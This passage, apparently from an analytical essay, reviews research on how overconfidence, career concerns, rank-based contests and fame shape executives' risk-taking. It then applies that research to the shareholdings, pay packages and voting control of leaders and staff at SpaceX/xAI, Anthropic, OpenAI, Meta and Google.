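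These executives' investment depended more on how much cash the company was generating. Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident executives dislike selling new shares because they think the market undervalues their company. They therefore invest too much when the company has plenty of cash and too little when it would have to raise money. In 2008, the same economists linked overconfidence to acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth.

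Overconfidence can also benefit shareholders. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives chose riskier projects and invested more in innovation. They also produced more patents and received more patent citations, even after the researchers controlled for research spending.

An executive might keep options for reasons other than overconfidence, such as tax, good private information or worry about how a sale would look. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) checked the measure against detailed personality assessments of chief executives. Those who held their options too long had several traits associated with overconfidence, but also some associated with lower ability. Their investment still depended more on cash after the researchers controlled for ability, so the measure seems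 to capture something besides generally poor judgment.

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, concluded that founders who ran large American companies were more overconfident than hired chief executives. They based this on the tone of the executives' tweets and calls with investors, their earnings forecasts and how long they kept their stock options. Cheerful tweets may be little more than marketing, but researchers can check an earnings forecast against what the company later earned.

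Overconfidence makes a founder's shareholdings harder to interpret. A founder who never sells has a strong reason to avoid ruin, but may be keeping the shares because they can't imagine the firm failing. Selling some shares may mean that a founder sees the danger more clearly, but it also reduces how much they would lose.

Overconfidence also limits what pay reform can do. The earlier gamble, which gives a firm worth 100 an even chance of being worth 160 or nothing, has an expected value of 80. But a leader who thinks the chance of success is 75 percent values it at 120. Replacing this leader's options with ordinary shares would remove the convexity from their pay, and a risk-neutral leader who knew the true odds would then refuse the gamble. The overconfident leader would still accept, and giving them more shares would make the gamble look even more profitable to them. Making them repay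 past bonuses after a failure would deter them less than it should, because they think failure is unlikely.

The threat of a large enough personal loss could deter an overconfident leader who is also risk-averse, but it would make a realistic leader turn down good projects. Correcting the overconfident leader's estimate requires someone else to judge the odds and have the power to stop the gamble. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors give up much of that oversight to win founders over.

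## Do reputation, rivalry and legacy make leaders bolder or more cautious?

Fear for their careers usually makes leaders cautious or likely to copy others in their industry. A contest with one large prize should encourage people to take risks, especially those who are behind, but the evidence that they respond this way is mixed. Some studies link leaders' desire for attention to extreme results, but they measure that desire poorly, and hardly anyone has measured the desire for a place in history.

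Many of these rewards depend on passing a threshold, such as the profit a board expects or the result a rival achieves. Suppose a leader's results follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, and the leader needs at least t. The chance of getting there is

N((m − t) / s)

where N is the bell-curve probability from the option formula. A leader who expects a profit of $10 million and needs $5 million to keep the job has an 84 percent chance of keeping it if s is $5 million, but only a 60 percent chance if s is $20 million. If the board demands $15 million, the chances are 16 percent and 40 percent. The same wish to keep the job makes the secure leader avoid risk and the threatened leader look for it.

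### The fear of visible failure

Most chief executives are fairly secure in any given year, so concern for their careers should usually make them cautious. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed how this can happen even if shareholders hire and fire managers. Managers want to build a reputation for ability, so, like lenders, they favor relatively safe projects, which are less likely to end in a failure they might be blamed for.

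A manager might refuse the launch described earlier, which enriched shareholders at the lenders' expense, because it also had a one in five chance of ruining the manager's reputation. Hirshleifer and Thakor point out that such caution can even benefit shareholders, perhaps because lenders who expect it charge less interest.

Managers mainly fear failures that other people will notice while it still matters to them. *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions*, a review by Hirshleifer (1993), describes managers' incentives to improve short-term signs of success, bring good news forward and delay bad news. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years might cancel a risky product and also cut maintenance that would prevent an accident ten years from now. Both decisions protect the manager's reputation, although cancelling the product makes the firm safer and cutting maintenance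 makes it more dangerous.

### Failing in company

Hirshleifer's review also covers managers who copy what the best managers seem to do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers may imitate one another's investments and ignore their own good information. This wastes information that society could use, but it can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations.

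The argument depends on what observers infer when two managers agree. Its main assumption is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides, 2011). Some of what determines an investment's value is unpredictable, so able managers can all be wrong at once.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all reach the same conclusion, which is right 60 percent of the time, while each poor manager might as well toss a coin. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and observers assume that each follows their own analysis. Once the result is known, the observers put these probabilities on the second manager being able:

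| | Same choice as the first manager | Different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 percent | 40 percent |
| Wrong | 57 percent | 27 percent |

The second manager looks better after making the same mistake as the first than after disagreeing and being right. Two able managers would have agreed, so a disagreement means that at least one of them is poor. If observers realize that the second manager is copying, they learn nothing from the agreement, and their estimate of the chance that this manager is able stays at 50 percent. That is still higher than it would be after a disagreement, whether the second manager proved right or wrong.

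These numbers depend on the strong assumption that able managers never disagree. But Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on the paper (2000) shows that herding doesn't generally require able managers' information to be correlated. The first manager's choice is evidence about which decision is right, so a second manager who wants to look right has a reason to follow it.

Herding makes leaders about as cautious or reckless as the rest of their industry. It also makes their firms' failures coincide. A bank's leader may feel safer making the same loans as other banks, but a lender or government that has to deal with all the failures at once would much prefer banks to make different loans.

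There is some evidence of both caution and imitation among mutual fund managers. Chevalier and Ellison (1998), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that the way fund companies dismiss young managers gives those managers a reason to avoid risk. Younger managers took less of the risk specific to their own choice of shares, and their portfolios were closer to what other funds typically held.

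### Why a trailing rival prefers a worse gamble

Economists call a competition a tournament when the prize depends on rank. Suppose that in a year firm A will be worth $100 million and firm B $90 million, and that the leader of the more valuable firm will win a prize, perhaps fame or a much better job. B's leader will lose if nothing changes, but could take a gamble that has a one in four chance of making B worth $120 million and otherwise leaves it worthless. On average the gamble leaves B worth only $30 million, but it raises the leader's chance of winning from zero to 25 percent.

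Whether B's leader takes the gamble depends on how much of the damage they would bear. A risk-neutral leader who owns 1 percent of B would lose $600,000 on average, so they would accept if the prize were worth more than $2.4 million to them. A founder who owns 20 percent would lose $12 million on average and need a prize worth more than $48 million. Fame might be worth that much to some founders, but a large stake makes the gamble harder to justify.

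If B takes the gamble, A's leader has a 75 percent chance of winning by doing nothing. A gamble with even odds of making A worth $130 million or nothing would win only half the time, so A's leader should not take it. But if A has three rivals like B, all committed to separate gambles, the chance that all three fail is only 42 percent, and A's leader does better by gambling too. If A were on course to be worth $125 million, its leader would again have no need to gamble, however many such rivals it had.

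*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models how competitors' risk-taking depends on their position in a contest. With two competitors, the one who is ahead halfway through always plays safe and the other takes as much risk as possible. With three or more, the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough. At the start, everyone takes the maximum risk, because whoever gets ahead can then lock in the lead. But the model assumes that taking more risk doesn't lower average returns and that finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

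### What fund managers do

Competition among mutual funds closely resembles this kind of contest. Savers put a lot of new money into the funds that did best the year before, and fund companies earn fees on the money they manage. In Chen and colleagues' data, the top 5 percent of funds grew by nearly 12 percent over the following year from new money alone.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, followed 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at midyear tended to increase their volatility over the remaining months by more than funds that were ahead. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new money depended on a fund's returns between 1982 and 1992, and from that worked out which funds would gain from more risk late in the year. They then compared the shares each fund held in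 September and December, as described in an earlier draft (1995). Funds changed the riskiness of their holdings in line with these incentives. This evidence is more convincing than volatility alone because managers choose the holdings.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the volatility test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse traced the earlier finding to monthly returns, which give biased estimates of volatility when one day's return is related to the next. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly ranks them by risk, and unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal. In a rising market, for example, the riskiest funds would be ahead in June, and their later return to normal risk would look like an attempt to protect their lead. After correcting for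 this, Schwarz found that managers who were behind did take more risk.

Chen and colleagues used daily data from 1999 to 2022, with more than 58,000 yearly observations. Relative to funds in the middle, the top fifth at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points, but the bottom fifth also cut theirs, by 0.34 points. Both changes are small for funds whose volatility averaged 20 percent. More clearly, funds with bigger leads cut risk more, by 0.63 points for each additional percentage point of lead. Leaders also became more careful toward the end of the year, as they would if they were protecting a lead.

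Their own model doesn't explain why the trailing funds became more cautious. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who do badly worry about being fired. The same worry would make B's leader less willing to gamble if failure meant losing a good job as well as the contest. The fund studies are decent evidence that people who are well ahead play safe, but it is still unclear whether those who are behind gamble.

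### Promotion contests

Senior managers inside a firm also compete for one large prize, the chief executive's job. Kini and Williams (2011), in *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, measured the prize by the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the next layer of managers. Firms with larger gaps were riskier. They spent more on research and less on buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer businesses, and borrowed more. The link with risk also appeared among financial firms alone.

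Chief executives may in turn hope to move to a better-paid job at another firm. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* compares each American financial chief executive's pay with the second-highest pay among chief executives of similar firms from 1992 to 2021. Institutions with larger pay gaps contributed more to systemic risk, the danger that distress at one institution will spread to others. Competition for better-paid jobs could therefore harm people outside the executives' own firms.

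As with stock options, neither correlation shows which came first. A risky firm may need an exceptional chief executive and pay more to get one, which would widen the pay gap inside the firm even if nobody took risks to get promoted. A contest for promotion can also reward caution. If the board usually promotes the manager who has made no serious mistakes, the front-runner and anyone close behind should avoid risk.

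### Fame and narcissism

Awards for chief executives let researchers study what happens after someone becomes famous. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) compared winners of national business press awards with executives who had seemed equally likely to win but didn't. The comparison matters because awards tend to follow unusually good years, after which results often get worse even without an award.

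The winners' firms later did worse than the others, both in profits and on the stock market. The winners received higher pay, spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and were more likely to manipulate reported earnings. Performance did not decline at firms where shareholders had strong rights. These results suggest distraction and self-indulgence more than a taste for large gambles. They also concern only people who have already won, and Malmendier and Tate say the overall effect is hard to assess because the hope of winning may have changed what executives did beforehand.

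Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, studied narcissism in 111 chief executives in the American computer industry from 1992 to 2004. They estimated it from the prominence of the executive's photograph in annual reports, the executive's prominence in press releases, how often the executive said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more the executive earned than the firm's second-highest-paid executive. Those who scored high changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, both good and bad. On average, their firms did about as well as the others.

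The measures of vanity are a serious weakness. A company may print a large photograph of its chief executive because it has had an excellent year rather than because the executive is vain. The pay gap is a worse measure, because Kini and Williams use almost the same number to measure the prize in a promotion contest. If firms with large gaps take more risk, the cause may be a vain chief executive or ambitious deputies, and the pay figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

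Later research has not fixed this. *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk Taking* (Strategic Management Society, 2024) describes a study in which narcissistic chief executives persuaded boards to put more money into risky strategies, partly by making discussions more optimistic. That study also measured narcissism through photographs, mentions in company reports and relative pay. *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* (Prague University of Economics and Business) reports that three researchers in Prague combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and could not tell whether such leaders help or harm their companies. The answer depended on how a study measured narcissism. Honsová and colleagues' abstract reports that executives' own questionnaire answers often had weak or even negative links to performance, while ratings by other people had small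 positive ones.

Praise might also make executives who are ahead of their rivals take more risk, even though the leader in a tournament should play safe. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) argue that signs of ability, such as recent success, make executives bolder, that bad signs make them timid, and that personality affects how strongly they react. If this is right, the executive in front may be the one most convinced that the next gamble will work.

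### Age and the last years in office

A leader close to retirement has less of a career left to protect, but also less time to recover from a mistake or enjoy a success. In *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, Serfling (2014) notes that theory therefore gives conflicting predictions about age. Serfling found that older chief executives ran firms with less volatile share prices. These firms spent less on research, operated in a wider range of businesses and bought more companies in unrelated industries.

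Older chief executives take slightly less risk. *Young CEOs Going All In*, a summary in strategy+business, reports that firms whose chief executive was 25 percent older had share volatility a little over 4 percent lower and research spending 8 percent lower. The average chief executive in the study was 55, so 25 percent older means about 69. *Age, gender, and risk-taking* (2021) links older chief executives and finance chiefs to lower firm-specific risk, but finds no effect on market-wide risk.

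The reason is harder to identify, since leaders may grow more cautious with age or cautious firms may choose older leaders. *How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* suggests that some of the caution is bad for shareholders, because older chief executives' research spending responded less well to their firms' opportunities. The pattern did not appear at better-governed firms. Career concerns seem to have the opposite effect, since they made young fund managers more cautious than older ones. Perhaps young fund managers still have to prove themselves, while young chief executives have already won the job. In Gormley and Matsa's takeover study, however, the firms that bought unrelated businesses for safety tended to have younger chief executives.

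Research spending in a leader's last years might show whether they care about what happens after they leave, since most of the benefits will come later. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives*, found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years, apparently to improve short-term earnings. Those who owned more shares cut less, which would make sense if they planned to keep the shares after retiring. Gibbons and Murphy had also predicted cuts, but in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* they found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in the final years.

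Retiring executives might spend heavily because they want to leave something lasting, or because their firm grew while they were in charge. They might spend little because they want a last good bonus. We can't infer much from either finding about whether they gamble with their firms' survival.

### Legacy can cut both ways

None of these studies measures legacy directly. An award shows that journalists admired an executive that year, and a large photograph shows at most that the executive likes attention. Researchers would need to know how leaders expect to be remembered decades from now, and whether that expectation changed a decision.

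How a wish for fame affects a leader probably depends on what they have already achieved. Suppose a leader will be forgotten if the firm carries on as it is. A gamble offers a one in five chance of a triumph that makes them famous, an equal chance of a collapse that makes them notorious, and otherwise changes nothing. A leader who wants fame more than they fear notoriety should accept. But a leader who is already famous gains little from a second triumph and would lose that fame in a collapse. Like an executive whose options are far in the money, this leader has good reason to be careful.

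Leaders can also protect their money from a firm's failure more easily than their reputation. Fuld could turn Lehman shares into cash before the bank failed, but he could not set aside part of his reputation in the same way. A founder with several successful companies may survive the disgrace of one failure, but most leaders are known to strangers almost entirely for a single firm. A leader who cares a great deal about being remembered well may therefore stay cautious even after cashing out.

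That caution depends on leaders expecting to be blamed. If several rivals are about to take the same risk, a leader may think that people will blame the whole industry, or that the disaster would have happened anyway. The leader can then hope to get all the credit if the gamble succeeds and only part of the blame if it fails.

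## What do the leaders of AI companies stand to gain and lose?

Most of the money that AI companies' leaders have at stake is in ordinary shares, so they lose heavily if their company fails. Elon Musk has hundreds of billions of dollars in SpaceX, which now owns his AI company. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has nearly $30 billion at stake, and each of Anthropic's seven founders has about $20 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has almost no shares in it. Options probably explain little about the risks these leaders want to take. Control may matter more, because some of them are very hard to dismiss and several say they want things other than money.

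### Musk's shares in SpaceX

SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites, took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and first sold shares to the public that June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk and his trusts owned about 4.77 billion shares outright before the sale. At the planned offer price of $135 per share, those shares were worth about $643 billion.

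Musk also had options on 350 million shares with a strike price of $8.40, and would gain another $44 billion by exercising them. Because the share price was 16 times the strike price, these options behave almost exactly like shares and have a vega close to zero. His salary is $54,080, while a 1 percent change in the share price changes his wealth by nearly $7 billion.

Musk could earn a further 1.3 billion shares under terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an earlier version of the same document. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion shares in 15 equal parts. He earns each part only if SpaceX reaches a certain market value, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A grant of 302 million shares in March has 12 market-value targets and requires data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts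 of compute per year. Neither grant has a deadline, but Musk must still be working at SpaceX when the board certifies the result.

Musk's SpaceX grants look like extreme options, because they pay nothing unless the targets are met and could then pay hundreds of billions of dollars. At the highest targets, their combined value would be $760 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*, puts the maximum at $1.1 trillion.

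The two grants probably don't make Musk want more risk. At the offer price, SpaceX was worth almost $1.8 trillion, so it had passed the first three market-value targets for the Mars grant and the first two for the other. It still had to settle Mars and build the data centers, which SpaceX calls "improbable." Gerut quotes a pay consultant, Eric Hoffmann, who puts Musk's chance of doing both at zero. Even if Musk met every target, his existing shares and options would be worth about $2.9 trillion, assuming SpaceX issued no other new shares. The two grants would add about a quarter to that.

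The hired executives' pay is closer to what the studies of options examined. In October 2025, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, received options on 3.5 million shares with a strike price of $42.40. The options were meant to reward growth. By the time of the listing, they were more than $300 million in the money, which gave her a large paper gain to protect. She cannot exercise any of them before September 2027.

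The finance chief, Bret Johnsen, has 4 million options that originally depended on free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for things like buildings and equipment. In January 2026 the board linked them instead to a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation and impairment, so neither the cost of a new data center nor the write-off of a failed one reduces it. For every $10 billion of this profit, Johnsen can exercise about 371,000 of the options, which would gain him $43 million at the offer price. This seems more likely than the Mars grant to encourage risky spending, because the target is within reach and the cost of a failed investment doesn't count.

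### Votes on shares he hasn't earned

Musk can already vote his unearned shares, which carry ten votes each. Gerut argues that control is the real purpose of the two grants, but Musk hardly needs the extra votes now. SpaceX expected him to have 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing, not counting his options. Without the unearned shares, he would still have had about 78 percent.

The extra votes from his unearned shares would let Musk sell more of his stake without losing control. When he sells a share with ten votes, it normally becomes a share with one. If he sold his one-vote shares first, he could sell about 94 percent of the shares he owns outright before losing his voting majority, compared with about 69 percent if he had no unearned shares. He could therefore turn nearly all of his stake into wealth outside the company and still control it.

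He has shown little sign of wanting to do this. He exercised no options in 2025, and he had pledged only about $32 million in shares as security for personal debts.

The March grant is better evidence that Musk values control. It replaced an xAI award that depended only on the company's valuation. Musk had already earned 25 million shares under that award, worth $3.4 billion at the offer price, and SpaceX cancelled them. The new grant covers about as many shares as the entire old award, with ten votes each instead of one, but he will probably never earn them. Someone who cared only about money would have had no obvious reason to accept this exchange. But the shares he gave up were only about half a percent of his holding, so the exchange doesn't show that he would give up much of his wealth for control.

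Fear of dismissal makes many executives cautious, but Musk has little reason to fear it at SpaceX. Only the holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he has more than 90 percent of those shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn investors about this in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*. Morningstar quotes Bebchuk as saying that believing Musk is the best leader now "does not imply that he will remain so forever."

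Musk would also still be very rich if SpaceX failed. He owns about 20 percent of the carmaker Tesla, whose shareholders have approved a separate pay package worth up to $1 trillion, according to the National Law Review. But Tesla partly depends on SpaceX. It sold xAI $506 million of goods and services in 2025, and a disaster at one company could damage Musk's reputation at the other.

xAI's merger with SpaceX made it less likely that a failure in AI would end the company. An independent xAI might not survive if its models fell far behind its rivals', but SpaceX would still have its rockets and satellites. SpaceX or its subsidiaries have guaranteed about $20 billion in payments on computing equipment that xAI leases, only about 1 percent of SpaceX's value at the offer price.

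### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives each founder's holding, based on the company's prospectus. The holdings range from 232 million to 244 million shares, worth between $19.2 billion and $20.3 billion at the offer price. Each holding is about 1.4 percent of the company.

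Options make up less than 1 percent of each Anthropic founder's holding, so the founders gain or lose about $200 million for every 1 percent change in the share price. Five of the other six founders hold slightly more than Dario Amodei, the chief executive. At least in their shares, the founders don't have the wide pay gaps that can make senior managers compete for promotion.

All seven founders registered to sell shares in the listing, but the October prospectus left blank the number each would sell. How much they sell could affect their attitude to risk more than the size of their stakes does. Suppose a founder has logarithmic utility, $20 billion in shares and $20 million in savings. A new strategy has a one in ten chance of making the shares worthless. The founder would accept it only if success raised the share price by at least 116 percent. If the founder had first sold a tenth of the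 shares for $2 billion, a rise of 32 percent would be enough.

That calculation may exaggerate how much such sums matter. Someone who could never spend $2 billion might not care much about having $20 billion instead, in which case their decisions would depend on other motives.

The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. If they do, they will personally bear a smaller share of both gains and losses, so the promise doesn't make their payoff convex. It might still make them bolder, because a second billion dollars adds little to a person's comfort but might do nearly as much good as the first if given away. Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

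Anthropic's founders together own about 10 percent of the company, but their control comes mainly from a special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they organized was to receive this single share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The share brings no money, and its percentage of the votes doesn't fall when the founders sell ordinary shares.

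Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since the beginning but has no say in the votes of the seven founders who will control the company. Anthropic says "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder," according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). The company's prospectus did not disclose the size of his stake.

Anthropic's founders have less power than Musk because a trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Amodei could therefore lose his job even if all seven founders wanted him to stay. Whether that makes him cautious depends on what the trustees would dismiss him for.

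### Brockman's stake and the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company, so it doesn't have to publish its leaders' holdings. Some details came out because Musk sued. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its mission in order to make money.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5 percent of it.

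If OpenAI failed tomorrow, he would be almost $30 billion poorer, even though he paid nothing for his shares. If Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia are right that executives treat paper gains as money they already have, he may be quite protective of his stake.

Brockman's position in 2017 was more like an option. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and he had no valuable shares in it. Turning it into a business could make him extremely rich, and if the business failed, he would lose no investment. That year he wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him in court about this entry and why he had not donated most of his earnings to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

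The entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about becoming a billionaire while OpenAI's future was undecided, because people have less reason to pose in a private journal than in an interview. It is much weaker evidence that the money changed any decision. Musk's lawyers picked the entry because it helped their case, and someone can wonder how to get rich while believing that the research needs investors. OpenAI argued at the trial that a nonprofit could not realistically raise enough capital to build advanced AI.

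The verdict doesn't settle whether Brockman or Altman acted for money, because the jury did not have to decide that. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for less than two hours and decided that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case.

### Altman's lack of shares

Altman told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers this a mistake. He said that having no equity had destroyed trust, because most people don't think about the world that way. He said he used to be very motivated by money, but there was nothing more he wanted to buy. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power,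 he said that "would be closer to true." He also said he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

If OpenAI doubled in value or became worthless, Altman's direct holdings would hardly change. That removes the incentive to inflate the share price, but also a financial reason to protect the company. He could still lose his job, his influence and much of his reputation. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days.

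In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman controlled at least $2.8 billion in investments outside OpenAI, and that some of the companies he had invested in did business with OpenAI. A supplier or partner could grow with OpenAI and make Altman richer, even though he owns almost none of OpenAI itself. He would also keep much of this wealth if OpenAI failed, as long as those companies don't depend too heavily on it.

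Giving Altman a large stake might not make him more careful. He would have more to lose if OpenAI collapsed, but he would also gain from a profitable product launched too early. In the same interview, he said that if OpenAI went public and missed its profit targets, the share price might fall a lot, and that the mission would come first. That is easier to say for someone with almost no shares, because an executive with a $30 billion stake would have to accept a large personal loss to act on it.

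### Leaders for whom AI is one bet among several

Some of the companies spending the most on AI already had very profitable businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He expected Meta to survive such a loss.

If a risky bet by Mark Zuckerberg reduced Meta's value, other shareholders would bear most of the loss. He controls 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to the Texas Lawbook, and the founders' shares have ten votes each. Someone who owned all of a company's ten-vote shares and no others could have 61 percent of the votes with about 13.5 percent of the shares. If that were Zuckerberg's position and Meta's value fell by $200 billion, he would lose $27 billion and the other shareholders would lose $173 billion. He would also receive only 13.5 percent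 of any gain, so his shares wouldn't reward risk the way stock options do. But his votes let him make the bet even if most other shareholders object.

Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly went much further, telling people inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. The source is the investor Gavin Baker, who was repeating what he understood Page to have said. Even if Page said it, he may have been exaggerating to motivate his team. Page no longer runs Google, though the founders of its parent, Alphabet, also have shares with ten votes each.

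If the remark was sincere, it would be an unusually clear example of a leader accepting a loss that would destroy the firm. Convex pay would explain little of that willingness, because a large shareholder would lose a fortune if Alphabet went bankrupt.

### Which of these payoffs are like options?

The table uses the planned offer price for SpaceX and the actual one for Anthropic.

| Leader | Stake | Shape of payoff | Cash already taken | Voting control | Stated motive |
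|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceX | About $690 billion, plus 1.3 billion unearned shares | Nearly a straight line, because he is unlikely to earn the rest | Exercised no options in 2025 | 82 percent of votes | Helping humanity survive by settling other planets |
| Each Anthropic founder | $19 billion to $20 billion | Nearly a straight line | Registered to sell in the listing, amount left blank | 50.1 percent of general votes, held jointly, but a trust elects most directors | The company's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit |
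| Brockman, OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion | Nearly a straight line today, but more like an option in 2017 | Unknown | A nonprofit governs OpenAI | Wondered in 2017 how to reach $1 billion |
| Altman, OpenAI | Almost none | Hardly depends on OpenAI's value | Few shares to sell | A nonprofit governs OpenAI | Impact, leaving a mark and, more than money, power |

Most of these leaders would lose money on average from a gamble that lowered their company's value on average. Replacing their options with shares would change very little, because they have few options that don't already behave like shares.

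They might still take such a gamble for a reward that other shareholders don't get, such as being first to build a famous technology. They would bear only part of the cost, like an owner-manager who enjoys comforts at the firm's expense. If a decision wasted $10 billion of their company's value, Musk would lose about $4 billion, Brockman about $350 million, an Anthropic founder about $140 million, and Altman almost nothing directly.

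Suppose each of them would pay $500 million for the fame of getting there first. Musk would refuse to waste the $10 billion for it, but the others would agree to. In this respect Musk has the best financial incentives of the group, even though he has the strangest pay package and is the hardest to fire.

The same arithmetic applies when leaders are cautious. An Anthropic founder who delayed a model for safety reasons, at a cost to the company of $10 billion, would personally lose only about $140 million. Leaders with small stakes bear little of the cost of pursuing their own goals at shareholders' expense, so it matters more whether those goals are reckless or responsible.

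Limited liability makes even a plain shareholding resemble an option when losses are large enough. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion. If one of its models caused $1.4 trillion of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, each founder's shares would become worthless. If the damage were ten times greater, the founders would lose no more on their shares, and the victims or governments would bear the rest. Owning more shares would give a leader a stronger financial reason to avoid accidents the company could pay for, but not to prevent an accident from growing beyond what the company could pay.

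### What can a stated motive prove?

Leaders can usually gain from how they describe their motives. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it did not want humans to have "the same fate as dinosaurs." Musk may believe this, but a prospectus is also meant to sell shares. Hoffmann, the pay consultant, told Gerut that the Mars targets were "marketing 101."

An executive's explanation for a decision deserves extra suspicion when it has changed. In September 2026, Altman said that safety was the reason OpenAI would not list that year. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) points out that the expected date had already been 2027 for months. Earlier reports had attributed the timing first to the valuation Altman wanted, and then to whether the company was ready. Stan adds that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. New safety concerns may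 have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had already made for other reasons. But the delay is poor evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety, since it might have waited anyway.

Admissions that make the speaker look worse are somewhat more credible, and Altman had little to gain by saying that power was closer than money to his real motive. But an admission can also flatter the speaker. Someone who already seems very powerful may prefer to sound candid about it, and wanting an important job sounds better than wanting to control other people.

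Actions tell us more about people's motives when they involve giving something up and the possible motives would lead to different choices. Amodei put about 2 percent of the shares listed under his name into charitable funds, which a purely selfish person would be unlikely to do, although tax relief may have reduced the cost. Musk exchanged shares he had earned for votes. If Altman could have had a stake like Brockman's, going without one has cost him far more than Amodei or Musk gave up. But he couldn't have known what it would be worth, and he now says he should have taken the shares.

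Even a sincere motive may not predict how much risk someone will take. A leader who wants to benefit humanity might delay a dangerous model, or hurry to release it because they trust their own company more than its rivals. A leader who wants money or fame could also do either. Predicting their choice also requires knowing how likely they think a disaster is and whether they expect someone else to build the same model if they stop.

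## What do the staff of AI companies stand to gain and lose?

Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of money in their company's shares. They would lose it if the company failed, and some of it if the company held back a profitable model for safety reasons. Few of them could stop a release alone, but they have far more power as a group, because an AI company is worth little without the people who know how to build its models.

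### How much stock do they have?

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That average was about six times what Google paid before it went public, adjusted for inflation, and the total equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Fore thinks the pay is mainly meant to stop rivals from hiring employees away.

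Staff of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they mostly sell through tender offers, where the company decides who may sell and how much. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million at investors' request.

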